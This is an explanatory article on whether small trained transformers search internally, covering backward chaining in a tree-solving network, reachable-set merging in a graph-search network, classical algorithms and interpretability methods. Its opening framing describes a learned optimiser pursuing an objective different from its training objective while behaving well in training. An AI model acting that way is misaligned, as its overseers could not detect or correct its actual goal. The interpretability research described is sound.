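# Search-like procedures in trained neural networks that match no textbook algorithm

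## What search algorithms do, and how researchers look for them in networks

A search algorithm is a procedure that finds a path, a plan or a move by working through possibilities in a fixed way until it reaches a goal. Programmers write such algorithms by hand. A neural network is a large mathematical function, and training adjusts its numerical weights a little at a time until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes down the steps it follows. Some small networks trained this way find routes through graphs or solve box-pushing puzzles, and researchers who reconstructed their internal steps have found procedures that match no named algorithm. This raises the question of whether such a network is searching or reaching the same answers by some other kind of computation.

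The question matters for AI safety because a model that searches internally for outputs that score well on some objective could have a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Good behaviour during training need not reveal the difference. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define the models they worry about by this kind of internal search.

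### The textbook algorithms on one graph

An example graph has eight points, or vertices, joined by one-way connections, or edges. Edges lead from the start, S, to A and B. A leads to D and to C, which is a dead end. B leads to E, D leads to F, and both E and F lead to the goal, G. Two routes run from S to G: S–B–E–G, which takes three steps, and S–A–D–F–G, which takes four.

Most classical search methods follow one template, set out in LaValle's standard textbook *Planning Algorithms*. The algorithm keeps a list of vertices that it has reached but whose neighbours it has not yet checked. At each step it takes one vertex off the list and stops if that vertex is the goal. Otherwise it adds each neighbour that it has not reached before and records the vertex that led there. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which vertex to take off the list next.

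Breadth-first search takes the vertex that has been on the list longest. On the example graph it works through S, then A and B, then C, D and E, then F and G. It checks all routes of one length before longer ones, so the first route it finds is a shortest one, and tracing the notes back from G recovers S–B–E–G. Depth-first search takes the newest vertex. If it tries A before B, it runs from S to A to C, reaches a dead end, goes back to D, and continues through F to G. It returns the four-step route and never follows the edge out of B. A third variant, A*, orders the list by the distance so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* also returns a shortest route.

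All of these can run backward, from the goal along reversed edges. A backward breadth-first search from G reaches E and F, then B and D, then S. It never reaches C, because no path leads from C to G. Bidirectional search grows one tree from each end and stops when they meet. After one round, the forward tree holds S, A and B, and the backward tree holds G, E and F. When the forward tree grows again, it reaches E from B, and the trees join because E is already in the backward tree. LaValle adds that one can grow and merge any number of trees, but connecting them becomes more complicated and takes more computation.

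Monte Carlo tree search, which became well known through computer Go, relies on sampling. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) divides each iteration into four steps. The algorithm descends the tree built so far to a promising position (selection) and adds a new position below it (expansion). It then plays random moves from there to the end (simulation) and uses the result to update the visit counts and average rewards of the positions it passed through (backpropagation). In our example, a simulation earns 1 if it reaches G and 0 if it ends at C. Random play from A ends at C half the time, while play from B always reaches G.

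The most popular version picks the next move to explore by a score that adds a bonus for neglect to the average reward. With a common choice of constant, the score is

average reward + 2√(ln n / m),

where n counts visits to the current position and m counts visits to the move in question. Suppose that ten simulations have started from S, four through A with two successes and six through B with six. A scores 2.02 and B 2.24, so the next simulation goes through B. Had only two of the ten gone through A, with one success, A would score 2.65 against 2.07 for B, and the algorithm would return to A despite its poorer record. The process stops when it has used up a budget of time, memory or iterations, and it then returns the most visited or best-scoring first move.

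Value iteration takes yet another approach, in that it constructs no route until the very end. It assigns every vertex a cost-to-go, meaning the smallest number of steps from that vertex to the goal. At the outset G has cost 0 and every other vertex has cost infinity. Each round then replaces a vertex's cost with one plus the lowest cost among the vertices it leads to, and G keeps its 0:

| Round | S | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
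|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | ∞ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the third round the numbers no longer change and the procedure can stop. To use the table, one moves to the neighbour with the lowest cost. From S, that is B, which has a cost of 2, while A has a cost of 3. The same table works for any other starting point. LaValle points out that trying every sequence of K actions takes time exponential in K, whereas K rounds of value iteration take time proportional to K.

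Each of these procedures handles candidates, keeps a record of what it has explored, evaluates, and has a rule for stopping, but these parts take different forms. The evaluation in breadth-first search is a yes-or-no test for the goal, while in Monte Carlo tree search it is a running average. In value iteration, the record is a table of numbers covering the whole graph, and complete routes are never candidates. Even hand-written algorithms therefore share no single data structure that researchers could look for to settle whether a network searches.

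### Two kinds of network

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, in small experiments, the labels of a graph's vertices and edges. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it, so the stream accumulates the updates of successive layers.

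Each layer has two main components. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Every position produces a query, a key and a value, and receives values mainly from the positions whose keys best match its query. If a position holds the vertex B, for example, attention could find the edge from B to E elsewhere in the input and copy E into that position. The second, a feedforward component, then processes each position separately. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and ends in a prediction, usually of the next token.

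The other relevant architecture is a convolutional recurrent network, which researchers trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. "Convolutional" means the network keeps a list of numbers for each square of the board and updates each square from the squares around it, using the same weights everywhere. "Recurrent" means it runs the same layers several times before each move, feeding its internal state back in each time and carrying it over to the next move. The network can therefore learn one small step and repeat it, and information can travel further across the board with each repetition.

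### Why fixed depth favours parallel procedures

A standard transformer cannot loop within a forward pass. Information moves only upward through the layers, which puts a hard cap on the number of sequential steps, as NicholasKees and janus (2022) note in *Searching for Search*. Layers also do not share weights, so if a procedure needs the same subroutine at five points in sequence, training has to produce it five times, at different depths. A language model can get around the cap by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass.

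Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the cap by counting the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out between two points at which a human could read an intermediate result. For Google's Gemma 3 language models at maximum input length, their upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the one-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Each operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar step, and one layer takes many of them. For a transformer, the bound grows with the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the input. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the chain gets longer each time the network passes on its state. The paper also draws on a 1987 complexity result about planning in Markov decision processes, a standard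 model of sequential choice. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit solves that problem in general, which suggests to them that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

The cap restricts some search procedures more than others. Depth-first search visits six vertices of the example graph one after another, and each visit depends on the outcome of the last. Monte Carlo tree search is at least as serial, since every simulation starts from statistics that the previous one changed. Value iteration needs only three rounds, and all the updates within a round can happen at once. Breadth-first search is similar if it expands a whole frontier together.

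One can go lower still. Let R₀(i, j) mean that vertex i reaches vertex j in at most one step, and build each later relation from the one before:

Rₗ₊₁(i, j) holds if, for some vertex k, both Rₗ(i, k) and Rₗ(k, j) hold.

Each round doubles the distance covered. R₁ includes the two-step route from S to E, and R₂ joins this to the edge from E to G, so doubling takes two rounds where frontier expansion takes three. The saving grows with the length of the route. A route of 1,000 steps needs ten rounds of doubling, compared with 1,000 rounds of frontier expansion. However, each round involves more work, because it considers every pair of endpoints with every possible midpoint, which makes 512 combinations on a graph with just eight edges. This tradeoff suits a network that does a great deal of work in parallel and very little in sequence.

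Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can carry out this recurrence. Their construction uses 18 layers plus two for each doubling, and many blank tokens as working space. It can decide whether a path exists in any graph of up to 128 vertices with 32 layers, or up to 2.1 billion vertices with 80. Under standard complexity conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for graphs of unlimited size, even if its width grows polynomially with input size. Because this result applies only when graph size is unlimited, it rules out very little for a small network on small graphs.

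A proof that suitable weights exist also does not show that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on a different problem, tracking the running product of a series of permutations. They trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers and found that about 4.8 extra layers doubled the length of series a network could handle. When they held the depth at six layers and varied the width, the width had to grow exponentially with the length. On that task at least, depth limited the trained networks much as the theory predicts.

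The doubling recurrence is well known. Merrill and Sabharwal take it from standard algorithms for graph connectivity. A network that uses something like it would seem strange only compared with the step-by-step searches most people have in mind, so saying that it matches "no textbook algorithm" could be misleading.

### How researchers look inside

Researchers can record every activation, meaning every number a network computes on the way to its output, but the numbers come without labels. Suppose a transformer receives the example graph and correctly answers that the first move is B. Researchers can use four methods to help find out how it reached that answer.

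A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read information, such as each vertex's distance from G, out of the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes on AlphaZero, a game-playing program, that appeared to detect how safe the king was. The probes might instead have detected the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety.

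Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a given activation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as the same graph with two different goals, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If it does, the answer depends on information at that location, but the test doesn't show how the network computed that information.

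Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average value. A drop in performance shows that the network relied on the component for those inputs, but not much about what the component did. The drop may also be partly due to the unnatural state that the removal creates. An unchanged score doesn't show that the component was unused, because another component may have taken over.

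Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis at once. The researcher states which activations matter and what each one represents, then replaces activations throughout the network with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the network still performs well, the hypothesis is consistent with what the network does on those inputs, but a vaguer or competing hypothesis might also pass the test.

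Another weakness of interventions is that features depend on one another, so editing one may disturb many. NicholasKees and janus give an example from arithmetic, where it is unclear how one could make a network treat 2 + 2 as 5 without wrecking its ability to add. They also warn that an experiment usually tests something narrower than the hypothesis behind it. A researcher may want to know whether a network generates candidate plans, but the experiment can only show whether it generates them in a format that the chosen method would detect. If a probe finds no queue of vertices or tree of moves, the network may still find a path to G by a procedure that stores its records in another form.

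## Backward chaining from the goal in a tree-solving transformer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a binary tree to a given leaf, then reconstructed much of the procedure it had learned. A binary tree is a graph in which the root has no incoming edge, every other vertex has exactly one, from its parent, and each vertex has at most two children. A leaf is a vertex without children.

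Every tree in the experiment has 16 vertices and 15 edges. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, each as a parent token followed by a child token, and then names the goal leaf and the root. The network outputs the path from the root to the goal one vertex at a time. The early vertices are hard to predict because, if the root has two children, only one leads to the goal, and nothing near the root shows which. The network can't write out intermediate steps, so it has to trace the whole connection between the root and the goal within a single forward pass.

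The network has six layers, each with one attention head, and 1.2 million weights. The team trained it on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and tested it on 15,000 trees it had not seen. They report that it produced the complete path correctly for 99.7% of these, which rules out memorisation as the explanation.

### Climbing from the goal

The example graph from the previous section becomes a binary tree if we delete the edge from F to G. S then leads to A and B, A to C and D, D to F, B to E, and E to G. The only route to the goal is S–B–E–G.

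The first layer prepares for the search in two ways. It copies the parent of each edge into the child token, so that in the pair E→G, the token for G carries both ends of the edge. This has to happen at the child token because this kind of transformer passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer also copies the goal into the last token of the prompt, which marks the current position, S. Linear probes support both claims. After the first layer, a probe could read the full edge from child tokens with an F1 score of 1.00 (an accuracy measure that counts both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), but from parent tokens with a score of only 0.19. The score for reading the goal at the current position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

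From the second layer on, the attention heads act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head takes the vertex that the previous layer added at the last position, finds the edge that has this vertex as its child, and copies the parent to the last position. Induction heads, a common component of language models, continue repeated text by predicting B when A reappears if B followed A earlier. A deduction head works in the opposite direction, from B back to A.

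On the example tree, the layers work as follows:

| Layer | Edge matched | Vertex added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | G, the goal |
| 2 | E→G | E |
| 3 | B→E | B |
| 4 | S→B | S, the current position |

The last position now contains the chain from G up to S. The vertex just below S on that chain is B, so the network outputs B. B then becomes the last token, and the next pass climbs from G again to find the vertex just below B. The climb does not involve A, C, D or F. The first layer only prepares for the climb, so a six-layer network can climb at most five edges this way.

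The team could confirm the roles of the first two layers fairly directly from the weights. In later layers the feedforward components mix the signals too much for that, so they turned to causal scrubbing. If the head in layer ℓ writes the vertex that lies ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same vertex in that place. In our example, one could take the output of layer 3 from any tree in which B sits two edges above the goal, however different the rest of that tree is. The team made such swaps for each head and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

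recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random).

Here L is the prediction error, measured for the network after the swap, for a uniform guess, and for the intact network. A result of 1 means the swap did no harm, and 0 means it left the network no better than guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 1. This is stronger evidence than the probe scores.

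On longer paths, the first four layers still passed the test, but the last two failed. Swapping their outputs made the network predict wrong vertices with confidence, so on these paths the two heads in those layers are not simply moving another step up from the goal.

### Paths longer than the climb

A tree with 16 vertices can have a path of up to 15 edges, three times as long as the climb can cover. The network handles many paths that are too long for one climb by running others in parallel, at token positions that have no other use. Some of these are punctuation marks, and others are parent tokens whose content the first layer has already copied elsewhere. The team calls them register tokens because they serve as working memory. Each one takes a vertex of the tree as a subgoal and climbs from there with the same deduction heads. In the last layers, the final position collects the resulting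 subpaths and joins them to its own, a step called subpath merging.

An idealised nine-edge path shows how merging saves steps. Its vertices run from v0 (the goal) to v9 (the root). By the end of layer 4, the last position has climbed three edges and holds v0 to v3. If one register token started at v3 and holds v3 to v6, and another started at v6 and holds v6 to v9, the last position can join the first fragment to its chain at v3 and then the second at v6. These two merges cover six edges, whereas two more steps of climbing would have covered two.

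The fragments will not usually line up so well, because the network does not choose the subgoals to suit the problem. Across 1,000 trees, each register position mostly favoured one vertex label. Position 36, for example, usually started from vertex 6, but switched to another if vertex 6 had not yet appeared in the prompt or was a leaf. The labels are random, so favouring one amounts to starting from an arbitrary place in the tree. The register tokens also come before the goal in the prompt, so they cannot receive information from it. Their subpaths would therefore be the same for any goal, and most will be irrelevant to the actual goal.

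Two experiments support this account. In the first, the team used the attention patterns to predict which subpath each register token should contain, then trained a probe to recover that subpath from the activations after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of about 93 out of 100. In the second, they replaced the register tokens' activations with those from other trees and measured the change in the network's preference for the correct vertex. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The network thus starts to depend on the register tokens at about the distance where the climb should reach its limit. But the second experiment also indicated that predictions on long paths did not depend only on the subpaths.

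Part of the remainder comes from a cruder mechanism in the last two layers. Their heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current position. Each attended edge lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent, and for most vertices these effects roughly cancel. Each vertex already on the path also lowers its own score. Because the heads skip the edges that lead to the current position's children, those children's scores are not lowered, and any child that has children of its own gets a net increase.

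At S in the example tree, the heuristic would make both A and B more likely and the dead end C less likely. If every contribution had the same size, A would beat B because two edges leave A and only one leaves B, even though B is the right answer. The heuristic steers the network toward legal moves from which the path can continue, largely regardless of where the goal is. It works better than one might expect because long paths leave few vertices for side branches. A path of 15 edges uses all 16 vertices, so the tree has no branches to choose between. When the team repeated the causal scrubbing but left the contributions responsible for the merging and the heuristic untouched, they recovered most of the performance at all path lengths.

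### How much of the network this explains

The team trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on lists in backward order, which run from the leaves up to the root. A random shuffle almost never produces that order, so the 99.7% figure and the reconstructed mechanism apply to largely different inputs. The team's preliminary checks suggested that the network does something similar on other orderings.

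The order of the edges matters because information flows only from left to right. In a backward list, the edge above any given edge comes later in the prompt, so the network cannot find the grandparent from the child token. In a forward list, that edge has already appeared. The network then climbs from all 15 child tokens at once, according to *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, the team's summary of the work. The same weights thus produce noticeably different procedures depending on how the prompt presents the tree.

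The team mostly studied one network. The attention patterns of several others of the same size suggested that they used something like register tokens, though not in exactly the same way. The network probably learned a mechanism that people can interpret partly because it had only one head per layer.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment using the original code and data. They found that the code scored accuracy token by token, which is more lenient than scoring whole paths. They also found a flaw in the generated trees, where a child off the main path always had a higher number than its parent. After they corrected both problems, a new network still got 99.9% of complete paths right, and they report that the original findings held. Their evidence comes from inspecting attention and activations, without new interventions, so it strengthens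 the case for the climb more than for the merging. They note that nobody has yet explained exactly how the network merges subpaths.

This gap makes it hard to say how far merging could scale. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that a network could in principle double the distance it covers at every layer, as in the recurrence described earlier, so six layers would be more than enough to cover 15 edges. Brinkmann and colleagues' network seems less systematic. It builds a few fragments from arbitrary starting points, uses whichever fit, and falls back on the heuristic when none do.

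### How training arrives at the backward route

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that training can produce a backward climb, in a simpler setting. Their transformer has a single layer and writes out each step. Every edge is a column of numbers with the parent's code in the upper half, x, and the child's code in the lower half, y. To take a step, the network compares the latest vertex with the children of all the edges and outputs a weighted average of the columns:

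output = (X; Y) · softmax(Yᵀ B x_last).

X and Y collect the upper and lower halves of all columns, x_last is the code of the latest vertex, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts only the matrix B. The ideal B gives a score of α when a child matches the latest vertex and 0 when it does not. Our example tree would have nine columns at the outset, seven for the edges and two for the root and the goal. Only the edge E→G has G as its child, so it receives the weight

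e^α / (e^α + 8).

With α = 5 this is 0.95, and with α = 10 it is 0.9996. As α grows, the average approaches a lookup that returns only the edge E→G. The next step starts from E.

Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, provably reaches a solution when the weights start at zero. To write the path from goal to root, the network needs a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε to bring the error below any chosen ε. To write the path from root to goal, it needs a second attention head and a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε^(3/2). In this second task, the trained network first writes the path from goal to root. When it reaches the root, the second head switches the direction, and the first head reads the path off in reverse. The proof assumes that the training trees are perfectly balanced and that the vertices have mutually perpendicular codes,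 but the trained network also solves trees of other shapes.

In Yang and colleagues' setting, the training examples spell out the backward path even when the final answer runs forward, so the direction comes from the data. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network only on forward paths, and Yang and colleagues' result does not explain how that network learned to work backward.

That outcome depends a good deal on the training problems. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) used graphs with several separate paths leading out from the start, one of which ends at the goal. A network could solve these by following the single path back from the goal, but standard training failed completely. During training, the network sees the correct earlier vertices when it predicts each next one. After the first step there is only one edge to follow, so the network can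 predict all the later vertices by copying from the edge list. Only the first vertex requires knowing where the path ends, and it provides too weak a training signal by itself.

Branching trees remove much of this shortcut. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that standard training stayed at chance accuracy (50%) on graphs with two such paths, no matter how much data they used. Its accuracy improved with more data on small binary trees that branched at every intermediate vertex. A network trained to predict several future tokens at once solved the two-path graphs. For a reduced version of that task, they proved that this training objective leads a two-layer transformer to attend to the goal first and then find the vertex before it.

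A mixture of path lengths probably helps too. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer on problems of a single fixed length, with no credit for solving part of the path. It learned to trace back three steps from the goal, with attention moving backward along the path from layer to layer. It failed at four steps, and adding layers or heads did not help. Xu and colleagues argue that a mix of short and long problems lets a network learn to trace short paths first and then extend this to longer ones. Maltoni and Ferrara saw this happen on the 16-vertex trees. After one pass through the data, their network predicted vertices close to the goal much better than distant ones, and it could complete only very short paths. When they instead asked for a yes or no on whether the root connects to the leaf, the network did little better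 than chance once they had removed the flaw in the data.

### One parent per vertex

The term "backward chaining" comes from symbolic AI, where it means a way of proving statements from rules. The program looks for a rule whose conclusion is the statement to be proved, then tries to prove that rule's conditions in the same way, until it reaches known facts. The path-finding task fits this description if we read the edge E→G as the rule "G is reachable if E is".

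The symbolic version needs more machinery, however, because several rules may share a conclusion and some may lead nowhere. The program has to pick one rule, store the others, and return to them if the first fails. It can continue for as long as memory and time allow, whereas the transformer's climb stops after five steps and cannot backtrack. The transformer makes up for part of this by running many climbs in parallel, including some from subgoals that don't come from the question. A symbolic program working from the goal would not need those extra climbs.

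In a tree, the transformer can work backward from the goal without a mechanism for comparing alternatives or recovering from dead ends. Every vertex except the root has exactly one parent, so each step up has only one possible result. Working down from the root is harder because a vertex may have two children, and the right one depends on a goal that may be many edges below.

Maltoni and Ferrara measured how much direction matters by training a two-layer transformer, too shallow to climb a long path internally, to write out the path between root and leaf in each direction. It reached 54% after 50 passes through the data when writing from root to leaf, but 99.7% after two passes when writing from leaf to root. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, conclude more generally that trees largely remove the need for genuine search. They point out that in directed graphs,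 a successful procedure must track where it has been and decide when to turn back.

The network links up to five lookups in the right order within one pass, on trees it has never seen, and it learned to do this from examples of forward paths alone. Subpath merging is closer to a choice, because the last position has access to several fragments, most of them useless for the current goal, and must use the ones that connect with its own chain. These fragments are not rival routes to the goal, since only one route exists. Without an account of the merging circuit, it is unclear whether the network tests fragments for a match or simply looks up the next one by its shared vertex. Whether either part of the procedure counts as search depends on the definition.

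If the edge from F to G is put back into the example, G has two parents. A deduction head that selects edges ending in G would match both E→G and F→G, and its attention would probably split between them. The reconstructed circuit has no mechanism for keeping the two resulting chains separate or for choosing the three-step route through E over the four-step route through F. A network for such graphs needs some way to track several possibilities at once, such as by storing sets of reachable vertices. Brinkmann and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with four heads per layer that found paths in general directed graphs, but these models had too many interacting parts for the team to work out their method by hand.

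## Merging sets of reachable vertices in a graph-search transformer

When a vertex can have several parents, a network can't simply follow a single chain of edges backward from the goal. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on such graphs. They found evidence that each vertex's token accumulates a set of vertices reachable from that vertex, and that the network merges overlapping sets from one layer to the next.

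The graphs are directed and acyclic, meaning every edge has a direction and no path returns to a vertex it has left. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names a start and a goal. The network outputs the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. The main model has six layers with one attention head each and takes graphs of up to 41 vertices. Unlike the tree-solving transformer, it lets information flow in both directions, so any token can draw on any other.

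The team also trained networks on graphs written as rules, such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur", and training went much as it had with bare graphs.

They measure the difficulty of a problem by its lookahead, which differs from the length of the path. Let P be the path from the start to the goal, and let the Sᵢ be the other paths that leave the start and share no further vertex with P. The lookahead is

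L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|),

where the bars denote a path's length in edges. Take the example graph again with the edge from F to G removed. The path S–B–E–G has three edges, and so does the longest wrong branch, S–A–D–F, so the lookahead is 3. If we remove D and F as well, the longest wrong branch is S–A–C and the lookahead falls to 2, because a search can rule out A before it reaches G. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, restate the measure as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to settle the next step. A single chain has a lookahead of 1 on this count, however long it is, since there is only one way to go.

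### Removing shortcuts from the training graphs

The team generated training data in the obvious way, by drawing random graphs. They ordered the vertices, gave each one between one and four parents from the earlier vertices, and picked the start and goal at random. Most of the resulting problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. A network trained on them did badly at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included such problems.

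The team therefore builds what they call the balanced distribution, in which every lookahead is equally common. To make a problem with lookahead L, they begin with a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and attach further chains of length L or L + 1 to the start. This forces a search of the right depth but leaves other clues. The start is the only vertex without an incoming edge, and every other vertex has exactly one, so a network could solve the problem with the one-parent climb from the previous section. To remove these clues, the team adds a chain that leads into the start, then more vertices with random numbers of parents and children. They attach these preferentially to vertices that already have many edges, so a few become hubs. Finally, they shuffle the labels.

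The six-layer network was trained on 883 million examples with lookaheads of up to 20, the largest that fit into the input. It was then nearly perfect on unseen problems with balanced graphs, ordinary random graphs and star-shaped graphs like those of Bachmann and Nagarajan.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) show that a good score can be misleading. They trained two-layer transformers to mark every connected pair of vertices in random undirected graphs with 20 vertices. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but scored close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains. They had learned to rely partly on how many edges each vertex had, rather than tracing paths. Two vertices with many edges are usually connected in a random graph, but they can also belong to separate clusters.

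### Doubling the reach at each layer

Saparov and colleagues propose a procedure in which each vertex starts with a set containing itself and its immediate neighbours. At each layer, attention selects a vertex at the edge of the current set and copies that vertex's set. The union of the two becomes the new set. A network could equally run this backward and store, for each vertex, the vertices that lead to it.

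The table uses a path of eight edges, from v0 to v8, to show why merging is fast. It assumes that an earlier layer has already stored at each vertex the next vertex on the path. The last column shows how far an ordinary breadth-first search from v0 gets in the same number of rounds.

| Merging layers completed | Set at v0 | Set at v2 | Set at v4 | Reached by breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
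| 0 | v0 to v1 | v2 to v3 | v4 to v5 | v0 |
| 1 | v0 to v2 | v2 to v4 | v4 to v6 | v0 to v1 |
| 2 | v0 to v4 | v2 to v6 | v4 to v8 | v0 to v2 |
| 3 | v0 to v8 | v2 to v8 | v4 to v8 | v0 to v3 |

In the third merging layer, the set at v0 reaches v4 and the set at v4 reaches v8, so joining them completes the path. Breadth-first search would still need five more rounds. The transformer finishes sooner because the sets at v2 and v4 were already growing before the set at v0 included those vertices. The tree-solving transformer also gained distance from subpaths it had built elsewhere, but it merged them only in its last layers, whereas this transformer can merge sets in every layer.

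Unlike the template for classical search, the network keeps no list of vertices waiting for expansion and has no rule for choosing the next one. It also has no stopping test, because every forward pass runs through all the layers. Much of the computation is irrelevant to the question. On the full example graph, the network would build a set for the dead end C just as it does for B.

The sets also don't record distance. If every merge on the example graph happens as early as possible, the set at B includes the goal, G, after one merging layer, and the set at A includes it after two. From then on, nothing in the sets indicates that the route through B is shorter. Training didn't favor shorter paths either. When a graph had several paths to the goal, the team picked one at random as the correct answer, and in testing they accepted a step along any of them.

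### Reconstructing the computation for one input at a time

Brinkmann and colleagues tested a hypothesis about each attention head by swapping activations. Saparov and colleagues wanted a method that did not require guessing the algorithm first. Their method reconstructs a graph of the network's internal operations for one input, and they repeat it for many inputs.

The method first identifies which attention operations matter, where an attention operation is the transfer of information from one token to another in one layer. In the last layer, the researchers change each attention weight into the final token, one at a time, and mark the operation as important if the score of the network's answer drops by more than a set threshold. They try both setting the weight to zero and raising it to the largest value in its row, because a token sometimes attends to every other token except one, and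 the exception carries the information. They then move to earlier layers and look for weights that affect either the answer or the operations already marked as important.

Next, the researchers work out why each important operation happens. They replace one vertex label throughout the input with an unused label, or blank out the position of one token, and check whether the match between query and key changes. If replacing the label v4 changes the match, then one of the two tokens contains information about v4, and the operation depends on that information.

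Finally, the researchers piece the operations together, starting from the first layer. Before that layer, each token contains only its own label and position. An operation counts as explainable if the two tokens already contain everything it depends on, and the receiving token then gains that information. The researchers discard any operation that isn't connected to the output by a chain of explainable operations. By their formula, a six-layer network with 128 input tokens needs 98,304 forward passes for each combination of input and altered feature.

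The earlier steps of the method assume no particular algorithm, but the test of the merging hypothesis does. The team classified operations as merges or as copies from vertices connected to the start or goal, and discarded the rest. They counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried that vertex's information from the first layer to the final token. They tested 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. The merging procedure explained almost all of the inputs in the trained networks. It did not appear in a network with random weights, so the method does not find it in every network.

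This is good evidence that the merges exist and that the answers depend on them. The evidence that nothing else contributes is weaker, because the test ignores operations that fit neither category, and the team acknowledges that other algorithms or heuristics may also run on some inputs. The reconstruction explains how information about the path reaches the final token more fully than how the network then picks one vertex as its answer, because it follows attention.

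Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets that could be available at that layer. A noticeable share of the merges were not maximal. For example, if v2 in the table above had missed its first merge and still held only v2 and v3, the second merge at v0 would extend v0's set to v3 instead of v4. The researchers attribute this to a lack of pressure in training to do better. The network has more layers than it needs for the largest graphs that fit into its input, so it can waste some of them.

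That may also explain why a second network, trained only on lookaheads of up to 12, could solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but none with longer ones. Three maximal merges cover eight steps and four cover sixteen, so a network that had learned to double its reach with each merge to get to 12 should have reached 16 too. The second network seems to have learned a patchwork of merges that is good enough for the distances in its training data.

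### Repeated squaring and pointer jumping

The transitive closure of a graph specifies which vertices can reach which others. The learned procedure closely resembles a standard parallel method for computing this closure, the doubling recurrence that Merrill and Sabharwal build into their transformer.

The same method can be written as repeated squaring of a matrix. The matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if i and j are the same vertex or an edge leads from i to j, and 0 otherwise. Each squaring multiplies the matrix by itself and replaces any positive entry with 1. A² covers all pairs up to two steps apart, A⁴ up to four and A⁸ up to eight, so the eight-edge path takes three squarings. Row i marks the vertices known to be reachable from i, so one squaring amounts to one round of merging at every vertex.

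Pointer jumping is a similar method for graphs in which each vertex has only one successor. Each vertex stores one pointer and, in every round, replaces it with the pointer of the vertex it points to. On the eight-edge path, v0 points first to v1, then to v2, v4 and v8. Pointer jumping wouldn't work on the example graph, because S has two successors and a single pointer could follow only one of them. Storing sets avoids this problem but takes more memory.

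Whether the learned procedure "matches no textbook algorithm" therefore depends on whether the textbook covers parallel algorithms. Repeated squaring, the parallel algorithm it resembles, combines every pair of sets that can be combined in each round, and works at any distance given enough rounds. The trained network skips some merges and does not generalise far beyond the distances in its training data. It also finds sets to merge sometimes by matching vertex labels that two sets share and sometimes by looking for positions one step beyond the current set.

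Even a test for whether each set's reach doubles with every layer could give the wrong result for this network, because the number of layers completed does not reliably predict how far each set extends.

### What depth allows and what training finds

Ye and colleagues prove that merging can triple, rather than just double, the distance covered with each layer of a simplified transformer, so L layers handle any undirected graph in which connected vertices are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. They also prove that this limit is exact for networks without negative weights. The distance triples because attention uses the stored information three times, in the query, the key and the value. If each vertex holds a set that extends r steps, two vertices up to 2r apart have overlapping sets, so attention can match them. Copying the second vertex's set adds another r, for a total of 3r. In a directed graph,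 overlapping forward sets do not justify this step, because two vertices may both lead to a third without either leading to the other.

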